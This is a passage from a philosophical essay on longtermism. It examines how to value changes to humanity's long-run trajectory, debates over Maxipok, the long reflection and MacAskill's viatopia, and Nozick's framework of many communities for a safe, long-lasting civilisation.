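The framework assumes that value is at least roughly a quantity, so that it makes sense to add it up. It also assumes that value is separable across time, which means that each contribution belongs to a particular period and counts the same whatever happens in other periods. Some views are inconsistent with the second assumption. For example, if the best history is the one with the highest average wellbeing among everyone who ever lives, then whether a new life improves history depends on how well people lived thousands of years ago.

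Separability also makes the order of events irrelevant. A million years of steady improvement counts the same as those years in reverse, though most people would surely prefer the improvement. Ord gives later value the same weight as earlier value, and leaves out any part of morality that doesn't concern value, such as unbreakable rules.

### Four ways to change the curve

Ord analyses four simple changes. An *advancement* brings all later progress forward by a fixed time, such as a year. A *speed-up* makes progress permanently faster, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, as saving a species might do if its existence is valuable in itself. An *enhancement* raises the curve by the same proportion at every moment, as a lasting improvement in people's moral values might.

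Suppose humanity now produces 1 unit of value a year, and this rises in a straight line to 9 units a year when humanity ends in a million years. The average is 5 units a year, so the total is 5 million units. In the table, *v*₀ is the value per year now and *v*ₑ is the value per year at the end.

| Change | Value added | Example | Units added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by a time *d* | about (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d* | One year | 8 |
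| Speed-up by a factor *s* | about (*v*ₑ − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/*s*) × *τ* | 1% faster | about 40,000 |
| Gain of *g* per year | *g* × *τ* | 0.01 units a year | 10,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor *m* | (*m* − 1) × *v̄* × *τ* | 1% better | 50,000 |

The advancement improves every one of the million years, but its total effect is the same as replacing one year at today's level with one at the final level. If the same rise from 1 to 9 took a billion years, the advancement would still add 8 units, while the other three changes would add a thousand times as much as before.

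These figures assume that humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the Sun has made the Earth uninhabitable. If humanity's own progress causes the end, for example through a dangerous technology, faster progress also makes the end come sooner. The advancement then loses 1 unit and the speed-up loses about 50,000.

### When an early end is unlikely

A safe civilisation has largely escaped that second case, because its end depends on the stars rather than on its inventions. It therefore benefits from reaching a better condition sooner.

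The benefit of speeding up progress may be small, however, because a civilisation at technological maturity would probably stop improving long before it ended. Suppose value rises from 1 to 9 units a year over the first 1,000 years and then stays at 9 for the rest of a billion years. Because the period of progress is so short, a 1 per cent speed-up adds only about 40 units, while a 1 per cent enhancement, which raises the value of every year, adds about 90 million.

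Reducing existential risk resembles an enhancement because both multiply the expected value of the entire future. In Ord's example, raising the chance of surviving a near-term danger from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies that value by 81/80, equivalent to an enhancement of 1.25 per cent. Removing the danger altogether would be equivalent to an enhancement of 25 per cent.

Reducing existential risk further adds little once the risk is low. Suppose a civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a billion years and produces the same value every year. Removing all the remaining risk would raise its expected value by only about 5 per cent, because there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which would on average come about halfway through. But if the annual risk of catastrophe rose tenfold, the civilisation would lose about 35 per cent of its expected value. It therefore has a much stronger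 reason to maintain its current safety than to increase it.

Enhancements would then matter most, but an improvement is a true enhancement only if it would never have happened otherwise. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably bound to happen, because farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. The first farmers may only have brought it forward. If a society adopts a moral reform 10,000 years earlier than it otherwise would have, that is worth only a hundred-thousandth as much as a permanent improvement of the same size over a billion years. The better a civilisation is at correcting its mistakes, the less its early reformers can permanently change. The most likely exceptions are values and institutions that become locked in.

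### Is survival nearly everything?

Bostrom has proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb Maxipok. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

One argument is that Maxipok needs a premise called Dichotomy: likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless, with very little in between, and nothing we do can change that. Bostrom said that existential risk would be a less useful concept if likely futures varied continuously in value. But he suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would "over time asymptote to the optimal track".

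MacAskill and Assadi divide the benefit of any action into two parts:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

Here *P*₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and *K*₀ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the same quantities with the action. The part before the plus sign is the benefit of a safer future, and the rest is the benefit of a better one.

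In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, reducing the value of the future by 5 per cent. If the full value is 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. A 5 per cent loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so anyone who followed Maxipok would choose the government and make the future worse in expectation. The government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent.

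Dichotomy would defend Maxipok by ruling out such cases. MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy, including Bostrom's suggestion that decent societies converge on something near the best. They reply to Bostrom that an immortal dictator might discover what was good and not care, or might avoid finding out.

Another argument for Maxipok is that value has a ceiling, so a large, happy and free society would already be close to the best possible. But it is hard to believe that badness has a floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Humanity could eventually reach about 10²² star systems. If goodness were capped at what a single system can hold and badness were not capped at all, even a minuscule chance of the worst future would outweigh the best one. Extinction would then look preferable to survival, so the argument would not support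 Maxipok.

The remaining argument is that the best uses of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses, so any future without them would be nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But when MacAskill and Assadi polled people informally, most would not accept an even chance of death in return for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, because neither result is much evidence about minds very different from ours.

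Even if that argument is correct, different groups might share the available resources. If people who want the best use control 30 per cent of them, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30 per cent of the maximum. Giving those people a slightly larger share would make the future slightly better, which contradicts Dichotomy. This objection is persuasive for a world of many powers. It is weaker if a singleton forms and devotes everything to one goal, though a singleton could also choose to divide the resources.

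### Surviving and flourishing

If futures can be better or worse by degrees, we can compare the value of making them safer with that of making them better. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) multiplies humanity's chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future if it does, measured as a share of the best feasible future's value.

With his illustrative figures of 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for the value of surviving futures, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best possible. Eliminating all the risk would raise this to 10 per cent. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do the same, since 80 per cent of 12.5 is 10. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise the expected value to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large as that from eliminating the risk.

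Whether removing the risk to survival is worth more than perfecting the futures in which civilisation survives depends heavily on how much of their potential those futures would otherwise achieve. If survival is 80 per cent likely and surviving futures achieve 90 per cent of their potential, removing the risk is worth more than twice as much as perfecting the futures. If survival is 99.9 per cent certain and surviving futures still achieve 90 per cent, perfecting them is worth about 110 times as much as removing the remaining risk.

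Valuing a future at 10 per cent of the best is also a stronger claim than it may seem, because MacAskill defines value by comparing gambles. Such a future is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free, bargaining has replaced war, and nature has recovered. If that world has only 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, then, judged by value alone, an 11 per cent chance of the best future would justify an 89 per cent chance of extinction. Their posted summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), accepts that intuition strongly favours the guaranteed utopia but concludes that it is mistaken.

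MacAskill once estimated the value of surviving futures at below 1 per cent. He raised the estimate to nearly 10 per cent after considering new arguments, then lowered it slightly to between 5 and 10. None of these changes came from observing how a future turned out, so further arguments could easily move the estimate again.

### Why might great futures be rare?

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the low estimate in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. They think very few futures would qualify unless people deliberately tried to find out what was best and bring it about.

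A single moral error might ruin an otherwise excellent world, and no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view. For example, a society could treat vast numbers of conscious digital minds as property. If it gave them full voting rights instead, they might soon outnumber people and take control, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. It could also fill the world with minds that felt constant bliss but had no knowledge or friendships. That would be a triumph if only experience matters, but an enormous waste if knowledge and friendship matter too.

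MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, each averages 0.5 but their product averages about 0.03. A future that scored 0.9 on all five would be worth 0.59. If one of those scores fell to 0.1, the value would drop to 0.07, although the average score would still be 0.74.

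The result depends on the factors being independent, as Moorhouse notes in a comment on the summary. If all five always had the same score, the product would average 0.17, more than five times as much, even though no factor's average had improved. Some correlation seems likely, because a society that reasoned carefully about the treatment of animals would probably reason carefully about digital minds as well. The result also assumes that the factors multiply. If they were added instead, an average future would achieve half the maximum.

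MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that most plausible theories of value are "fussy", meaning that few futures come close to the best by their standards. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible in the reachable universe.

Theories with a ceiling on value look more forgiving, but the details matter:

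- If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small that value still grows almost in proportion to resources.
- If it applies to humanity's contribution, with good and bad things totalled separately, then using as little as one part in 10²² of the resources for bad things could prevent a mostly great future.
- If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, great futures are fairly easy to reach. But a tiny change in the balance could then turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

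A commenter called OscarD suggested avoiding those sudden swings by multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off as numbers grow. MacAskill replied that Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this type, and that it probably still implies that near-term extinction would be good.

For anyone who thinks all futures can be measured on one scale, this is a fairly strong case against the view that a great future is easy to reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly leave aside theories on which some futures can't be compared, though they don't call such theories unreasonable. This is a large omission, because someone who thinks a quiet civilisation on Earth and a vast one among the stars are good in ways that can't be ranked against each other would not accept that the first has only a tiny fraction of the second's value.

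### Would people come to agree on what is good?

Even if very few possible futures are great, reaching one may not be hard for people who aim for it. Very few ways of arranging metal produce an aircraft, but engineers routinely build aircraft because they aim to. If people in a secure and reflective society gradually worked out what was good and wanted to bring it about, great futures could be common.

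There are some reasons for hope. People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and most societies have turned against slavery. Future people would have far more time to reflect, and perhaps advisers wiser than any human philosopher. They would also be extremely rich, and someone who already had everything they wanted for themselves might spend nearly all further wealth on moral aims, even if they cared about them only slightly.

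In "Convergence and Compromise", the next essay in the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will be enough. Much of what people agree on today is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values achievement both want to cure diseases, but they might design very different minds once those diseases were gone. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone 10 metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but small differences in direction could leave them far apart after 100 miles.

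Past progress is also an uncertain guide, since people today judge it by their own values. And many groups won better treatment by organising and protesting, which chickens cannot do. Digital minds might not be able to either, if their makers designed them never to complain.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn each year. This is weaker evidence that they are ungenerous than it seems, because they reinvest most of their income. Their giving is perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

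MacAskill and Moorhouse also make a more general argument. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien to ordinary concerns that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. The first half is speculative because nobody knows how strange the moral truth would seem after thousands of years of honest reflection. People have also sometimes accepted moral demands that their ancestors would have found absurd.

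Full agreement may not be necessary, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to find the right values and then trade and compromise with everyone else.

Carl Shulman raised a different objection in a comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. He argued that if the value of the future depends on getting a great many fragile things right, fixing a few of them still ends in failure. An intervention might multiply the value by ten, but only from one ten-billionth of the maximum to one billionth. He concluded that worlds where wisdom, wealth and bargaining reliably lead to good outcomes matter much more, and that the priority is to prevent disruptions to them, such as a permanent dictatorship.

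Suppose we live in one of those worlds, and it would achieve 90 per cent of the maximum if it avoided a worthless dictatorship. Reducing the chance of that dictatorship by one percentage point would add 0.9 per cent of the maximum, which is 10 million times as much as the tenfold improvement adds in the fragile world. Unless the fragile world is millions of times more likely, people should mostly act as if they lived in one of the others.

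MacAskill largely agreed, provided that good outcomes are likely because people converge on the right values. He added that value might depend on five factors rather than a hundred, in which case improving a few could achieve a lot. But if Shulman is right, that partly restores the case for Maxipok, because permanent dictatorship already counts as an existential catastrophe, and a society that reliably improves itself mainly needs protection from events that would stop it improving.

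### Can anyone steer the far future?

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his position. Even if the future's quality matters more than survival, people today may be unable to affect it predictably. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* offers a way to measure this problem.

In Tarsney's model, an action puts the world into a better state than it would otherwise have been in. Later events can cancel the difference by undoing the improvement, or by bringing about the same improvement in a world where the action never happened. If such events occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the difference lasts 1/*r* years on average.

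Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries yields about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on existential risk raises humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years by an assumed 2 in 100 trillion. If humanity later settles other star systems, spending on existential risk is better as long as its effect lasts at least 7,400 years on average, which means that *r*, the annual rate at which such effects end, is below about 0.000135. If humanity stays on Earth, the effect has to last about 83 million years on average, which means that *r* is below about 0.000000012.

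These thresholds are deliberately demanding. If the money reduced the risk 5,000 times as much and civilisation became 100 times as valuable, the threshold for staying on Earth would rise to about 0.006 a year, or an average of roughly 170 years. The exact figures therefore mean little, but *r* clearly matters.

In a very stable civilisation, *r* might be close to zero for survival, because catastrophes would almost never happen, but it could still be high for other outcomes. Tarsney expects reforms of values and institutions to have a higher *r* than efforts to ensure survival, because later generations can more easily reverse a reform or make it themselves.

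In a safe civilisation that kept debating and revising its laws, the effect of an early reform might last 1,000 years on average. A 1 per cent improvement that lasted that long would be worth as much as 10 extra years of civilisation, while one that lasted a billion years would be worth as much as 10 million.

The main reply is that *r* may not stay constant. MacAskill and Assadi think that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. If lock-in happened, a reform would only have to survive until society's institutions became permanent. With a 1 per cent chance of reversal each year, a reform would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving for 1,000. Early reformers can therefore expect to shape the far future if lock-in comes soon, but to have very little lasting influence if civilisation keeps its choices open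 for many centuries.

Tarsney also raises the possibility that civilisation survives but drifts unpredictably between good and bad conditions. Ensuring its survival could then have almost no expected value. Tarsney doubts this, because the good and bad periods would have to cancel out almost exactly.

People might still be able to change how such a civilisation drifts. Suppose a good society has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad in any century, and a bad society has a 1 per cent chance of recovering. Over a very long time, civilisation would spend half the time in each condition. If better institutions doubled the chance of recovery, it would spend two thirds of the time in the good one. For this to work, civilisation would have to keep its ability to recover, even if particular reforms did not last.

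## Should a safe civilisation aim for a final state or keep its choices open?

A civilisation that expects to last a billion years could design an ideal society and build it, or fix one problem at a time with no ideal in mind. Because it has so much time, it could also postpone its largest decisions until it understood them better.

### Designing the ideal society

Utopianism, in the strict sense, means working out what the best society would be and then creating it. It requires somebody with the authority to choose the design and the power to carry it out. If the design is ideal, somebody must also stop later generations from spoiling it. Plato's *Republic* gives all these tasks to philosophers, who control education, breeding and music.

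In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) objects that people in every generation have been confident about their ideal societies, and that their descendants have found the mistakes obvious. Such a mistake would do far more damage in a civilisation that could preserve it for millions of years.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick doubts that one ideal society exists. He lists three dozen people, including Socrates, Picasso, Gandhi, Ayn Rand and Frank Sinatra, and challenges readers to describe the society that would be best for all of them. Even if there were one, he thinks nobody could discover it by planning. We would smile at cave dwellers who tried to design the best society for all time, and he suggests that we may not be much better placed to do so.

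Nozick contrasts "design devices", which produce a single plan, with "filter devices", which start with many candidates and eliminate the bad ones. A filter requires less knowledge, because people only have to recognise what they don't want. But it requires many different societies and the freedom to abandon those that fail, and a utopian government would have to take that freedom away.

### Fixing the worst problem first

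In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper wanted governments to fight the most urgent evils instead of pursuing an ideal. He called this "piecemeal engineering". People can compare the result of a small reform with what they expected, and reverse the reform if it fails. If a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage. The futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopia" is a similar idea, a society that gets slightly better each year without heading for any final form.

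Piecemeal reform mostly needs institutions that already exist, such as elections, courts, a free press and honest statistics. MacAskill sees a lot of merit in it but compares it to climbing by always stepping upwards. The climber may end up on top of a small hill, unable to reach the mountain next to it without first going down.

It also gives little guidance when several huge problems arrive together. MacAskill's example is whether to develop AI quickly, to cure diseases and end poverty, or slowly, to become wiser and safer first.

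Irreversible choices are the greater difficulty for a civilisation that is already safe. People can't settle them by trial and error, because they can't undo the trial. These choices may also not look urgent. A society could lock in its values through many small steps, none of which was the most pressing problem at the time.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill proposed that a safe civilisation should stop to think before it does anything irreversible. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's (2020) *Quotes about the long reflection*, describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity works out what is ultimately valuable. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, collects other suggested lengths, from centuries to millions of years.

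The pause would apply to irreversible decisions, above all the settlement of other star systems. In *The Precipice*, Ord expects people to go on pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice, and says many might take only a passing interest in the reflection. Humanity would need only enough confidence in its general direction before each irreversible step, not an answer to every moral question.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a passage in which MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He hoped they would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one, or at least find a goal that people with different values could all support. It is unclear who would decide that they had done either.

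Delaying for 10,000 years to reflect would sacrifice very little. That is 0.001 per cent of a billion years, so even if those years were worth nothing in themselves, the reflection would be worthwhile if it improved the rest of the future by slightly more than that. Ord estimates that each year of delay permanently puts about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of range, which adds up to 1 in 500,000 over 10,000 years.

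However, the civilisation has to be safe before it begins a long reflection. At a constant existential risk of 1 per cent per century, it would have a 63 per cent chance of not surviving 10,000 years of reflection. At 1 in 10 billion per year, that chance would be about one in a million.

### Who would enforce the pause?

Hanson thinks that stopping irreversible change would take far more control than its supporters realise. The discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his argument that many small choices, made by people who influence one another, can add up within decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, millions of people bought cars, and the world's cities were rebuilt around them without a vote. An authority that prevented such changes for centuries would have to supervise ordinary life much more closely than one that only had to prevent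 nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says it would deserve to be called a world government.

The pause might also never end. People who grew up in a static society would come to see it as normal and even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going for ever. If 20 blocs had to agree and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of doing so, there would be only a 12 per cent chance that they all agreed, and a single bloc that always refused would make agreement impossible. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a pause meant to prevent such catastrophes could cause one.

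One reply in the discussion is that a long reflection could permit any change that people could in principle reverse, however difficult, and forbid only the rest. Someone who shared Hanson's doubts answered that if reversal can be arbitrarily difficult, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. The rule would therefore need a limit on how difficult reversal could be, and people would argue about where to set it.

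But postponing a short list of decisions would not require anyone to supervise ordinary life. The list might include settling other stars, adopting permanent constitutions and creating minds designed never to dissent. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. His objection is very strong against freezing a whole society for thousands of years, but much weaker against postponing a few decisions.

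Other participants pointed out that most of human history was static and that many people dislike change. That makes a pause easier to maintain, but it also supports Hanson's fear that nobody would end it.

Stocker objects that humanity would have to make some of its most important decisions before the reflection could begin. Removing the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, and thinking well enough might require people to alter their own minds, but the reflection is supposed to examine both decisions. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry raises the possibility that reducing existential risk and keeping options open conflict too often to be treated as separate stages. If so, people have to do some of the reflecting while still building protective institutions, and should prefer institutions they can later dismantle.

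Stocker also expects some groups to break the pause. The first to settle the galaxy might gain an enormous advantage, and people have less reason to wait the more they expect someone else to break the pause. About 500 generations would also have to make sacrifices for descendants more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. In Ord's version, those sacrifices would be small because most progress would continue, but the incentive to be first is harder to remove.

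The reflection might also fail to produce an answer. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine values can conflict, so no society can realise them all. Athens and Sparta each had virtues that the other could not have adopted without ceasing to be itself. Even then, the reflection could help people divide resources fairly between ways of life, though it would not give civilisation a single purpose.

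People may also be bad at reflection. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai argued that most people lack the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that they disagree strongly about which arguments are better. *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes that humanity first spend a long time correcting flaws like these, and acknowledges that this effort might fail.

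AI might do thousands of years of thinking in a few days, which would greatly reduce enforcement problems. But Stocker notes that people could make irreversible mistakes while building such an AI. MacAskill no longer assumes that the reflection has to be long, and thinks superintelligence could make it short.

### Viatopia

MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a more general goal, which he calls viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". Viatopia is an intermediate stage in which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to higher ground for travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know their destination but could find it more easily once they can see the landscape.

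A viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. An outcome is the whole history of a society, so its value can depend on how the society came about.

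By this definition, a viatopia does not have to be safe. A society with a 56 per cent chance of a future worth 90 per cent of the best, and a 44 per cent chance of extinction, would just qualify, while one that was certain to survive but would only ever achieve 10 per cent of the best would not. The standard also depends on today's prospects. If humanity had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever settling other stars, the best feasible outcome would probably not include such settlement, and a far more modest society could count as a viatopia.

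MacAskill suggests what a viatopia might contain by adapting an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods would be useful whatever future its people were aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list has five:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other destructive competition
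- the ability to gain from trade
- very low catastrophic risk

A society would also need to be able to guide its own future. MacAskill wants it to keep many futures possible, make people willing and able to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decision-making should help people achieve what they value, and its structures should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. Very low catastrophic risk is only one of the ten items on his list, and a very safe society could lack most of the others.

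MacAskill described the essay as the first in a series. By late April 2026, Forethought had listed no second essay with viatopia in its title, but he developed the idea in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He favours distributing power widely, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong values and hear too little criticism to correct them. He acknowledges the opposing argument that a few powerful actors might be better at getting humanity through a period of intense danger, but that argument is much weaker once the danger has passed.

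Distributing power widely can make it harder to fund moral causes that many people care about only slightly. Suppose a million people each care about a cause, but not enough to give a dollar to it. All of them might still vote for a rule that takes a dollar from everyone, because each would give up one dollar and the cause would receive a million. Without a binding rule, each would be tempted to drop out. In future, people might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the cause. MacAskill thinks this is a reason to have some authority that can enforce collective decisions. A viatopia might therefore need the power to tax as well as a great deal of free debate.

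Existing institutions might provide much of this. A commenter called Simon proposed competitive markets, with taxes on harmful activities and laws against monopoly. Ord replied that even perfect markets guarantee only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is compatible with billions of people living in poverty. Simon agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution.

David Mathers asked why people who are bad at designing utopias should be any better at designing viatopias. This question has a good answer for some items on the list, since avoiding war helps with almost any goal, but it is harder to answer for the steering conditions. A society can't arrange for better arguments to win unless it has some way to recognise them, and its method may be as controversial as any utopia.

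Simon also asked when viatopia and piecemeal reform would recommend different actions, since reformers already want most of the primary goods. MacAskill answered in the interview that reformers might rush to build superintelligence because it could prevent so many deaths, whereas someone aiming for viatopia might accept a delay to avoid locking in a bad future. Wiblin pointed out that a risk of AI killing everyone soon would also be a near-term problem. MacAskill replied that piecemeal reform provides no way to decide which problem matters more. But reformers who gave the far future more weight would often agree with him. The two approaches differ most clearly over choices that could bind everyone later without harming anyone now.

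### Many communities with free exit

Nozick proposes a world of many communities that people may join or leave, rather than a single ideal society. He writes that "utopia is a framework for utopias", in which nobody may impose a vision on anyone else. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) explains that the framework is libertarian but the communities don't have to be. One could have private property, another could be a commune, and a third could organise public life around a religion. The framework filters communities because people leave the ones they dislike, and successful ones grow or are copied.

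Somebody has to protect people's right to leave their community. Nozick gives this job to a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud. It would have to be stronger than any of the people he calls "imperialistic utopians", who want to force everyone into one kind of community (discussed in Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*). In "Archipelago", a similar proposal by the blogger Scott Alexander, communities live on separate islands under a central government that keeps the peace between them and guarantees the right to leave.

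A right to leave doesn't help people whom no other community wants, and it may be worth little to people who can't afford to use it. A Hutterite farming colony in Canada held all property in common and expelled some men after they joined another church. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the men were not entitled to a share. A government could make communities pay people who leave, or support those people from taxes, but either policy would go beyond Nozick's minimal state. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, argues that the minimal state would be closer to a nightmare than a dream for the old, the sick and the poor.

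Children have not chosen their community. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* warns that parents in an isolated community may neglect their children's education so badly that the children can't live anywhere else. Nozick says that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, but he doesn't say who would ensure this. The US Supreme Court faced a version of this question in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice Douglas objected that the court should have considered what the children wanted. A government that inspected every school and spoke to children in private would protect them better, but it would be much more intrusive than the one Nozick had in mind.

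The filter may also favour communities that keep people in. Suppose an open community and a closed one start at the same size and have the same birth rate, but 10 per cent of each generation leaves the open one and only 1 per cent leaves the closed one. If neither attracts newcomers, the closed community will be nearly seven times as large after 20 generations, even if it is a worse place to live.

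Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, describes how advanced AI could make this worse. One culture might spread until it replaced all the others, or communities might defend themselves against outside influence so thoroughly that nobody could move between them. They might even create members who never wanted to leave, so a guaranteed right of exit would change nothing. Ramsahoye also worries about a milder failure, in which good and bad communities exist side by side for ever and nobody learns from the comparison.

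A very safe civilisation would need still more from its central government. If there were 1,000 communities and the total existential risk had to stay at 1 in 10 billion per year, each could contribute only about 1 in 10 trillion. Someone would have to be able to inspect every community for dangerous weapons.

"Paretotopia", by the engineer Eric Drexler, offers communities a reason to accept such a system. He argues that AI could produce so much wealth that everyone would get far more of what they want by cooperating, and that making sure this happens matters much more to most people than the size of their share. Suppose a country has a third of the world's resources, and cooperation would make the world 1,000 times richer. Even if the country's share fell to a tenth, it would have 300 times as much as before.

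Trade works less well for anyone who values every additional resource as much as the last. For them, tripling their share is worth as much as tripling the whole world's wealth. MacAskill gives the example of two groups that both want to fill the universe with happy lives but disagree about what happiness is. They may have little to gain from a compromise if each thinks the other's version is almost worthless. His biggest worry about relying on trade is extortion, since a group could threaten to do something terrible unless others paid it not to.

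### A decision about other star systems

Suppose a safe civilisation has ships that can reach other stars, and a group of volunteers wants to leave. Later ships might never overtake them, so the first settlers could keep whatever they claimed. The approaches differ on what the civilisation should do.

| Approach | May the settlers leave now? | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian design | Only if the plan includes it | Planners whom everyone has to obey |
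| Piecemeal reform | Probably, since they are harming nobody | Ordinary safety regulation |
| Long reflection | Not until the reflection ends | A worldwide ban, perhaps for thousands of years |
| Viatopia | Probably not yet | A temporary ban and a process for deciding how to govern space |
| Nozick's framework | Yes, because people may always leave | A state that protects their departure |

MacAskill has suggested banning settlement outside the solar system until 2100, because he thinks society can't yet work out how to govern space or divide it among nations and people. He calls this a "lock-out", a binding decision meant to keep a larger decision open. A piecemeal reformer could come to the same conclusion, but might not see a problem until a ship was ready to launch, when it could be too late to negotiate a treaty.

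Nozick's framework gives reasons both for and against a ban on interstellar settlement. A ban would take away the freedom to leave, which is the one thing the framework is supposed to guarantee. But the settlers' children would grow up light years from any other community, with no realistic way out, and nobody could arrive in time to help if their parents founded a tyranny.

The longer the ban has to last, the more likely it is that someone will break it. If the chance of a violation were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of one before 2100 would be about 7 per cent, but over 10,000 years a violation would be practically certain. For a ban to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, its chance of failing each year could be no more than about 1 in 95,000.

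Safety might be a reason to let settlers leave for other stars. *Is eventually expanding beyond our solar system necessary* raises the question of whether keeping extinction risk very low for a long period requires such settlements. It probably doesn't for the next few thousand years if risk on Earth is already close to zero. Over billions of years the answer changes, because the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable.

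### Can choices stay open too long?

An option that nobody uses is worth very little. Stocker asks why a civilisation that had enjoyed 10,000 years of philosophy would want to stop. One reader of MacAskill's essay welcomed the prospect of never stopping and proposed a viatopia "all the way down", which would never settle on a final answer and could always improve.

Waiting to make an irreversible choice can stop being worthwhile even when there is more to learn. Suppose a civilisation with a billion years left must choose between two irreversible plans, one worth 100 and the other 10, but has no idea which is which. Choosing now is worth 55 on average. Studying for 10,000 years would give it a 90 per cent chance of identifying the better plan, a million years 99 per cent, and 10 million years 99.9 per cent. If the years of waiting produce nothing, the three delays are worth about 91, 99.0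 and 98.9 on average. The civilisation should therefore study for about a million years and then choose.

In practice, waiting would lose less value, because people would be living good lives in the meantime. A civilisation also loses little by leaving many choices open for ever. For example, it can benefit from a constitution for a million years without making it permanent. But never settling other stars would mean giving up nearly all the resources within reach, an enormous loss on any view that values a larger civilisation.

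A civilisation that keeps its choices open could put them off until the end, because each delay seems small. Another century uses up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so every generation could reasonably decide to think a little longer. A deadline such as MacAskill's 2100 forces people to reconsider, but they could keep extending it. They could make this harder by requiring a larger majority for each extension than for the last. The ban would then eventually lapse even if there were still good reasons to keep it, so this rule would suit a ban on star settlement better than one on weapons that could end civilisation.

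## Why is such a civilisation so hard to imagine?

Most people can't picture life in a safe civilisation thousands of years from now, which makes it harder to choose between approaches such as piecemeal reform and viatopia. Distant social change is hard to predict, descriptions of ideal societies tend to put readers off, and many of the problems that occupy people today might no longer exist.

### How far ahead can anyone predict?

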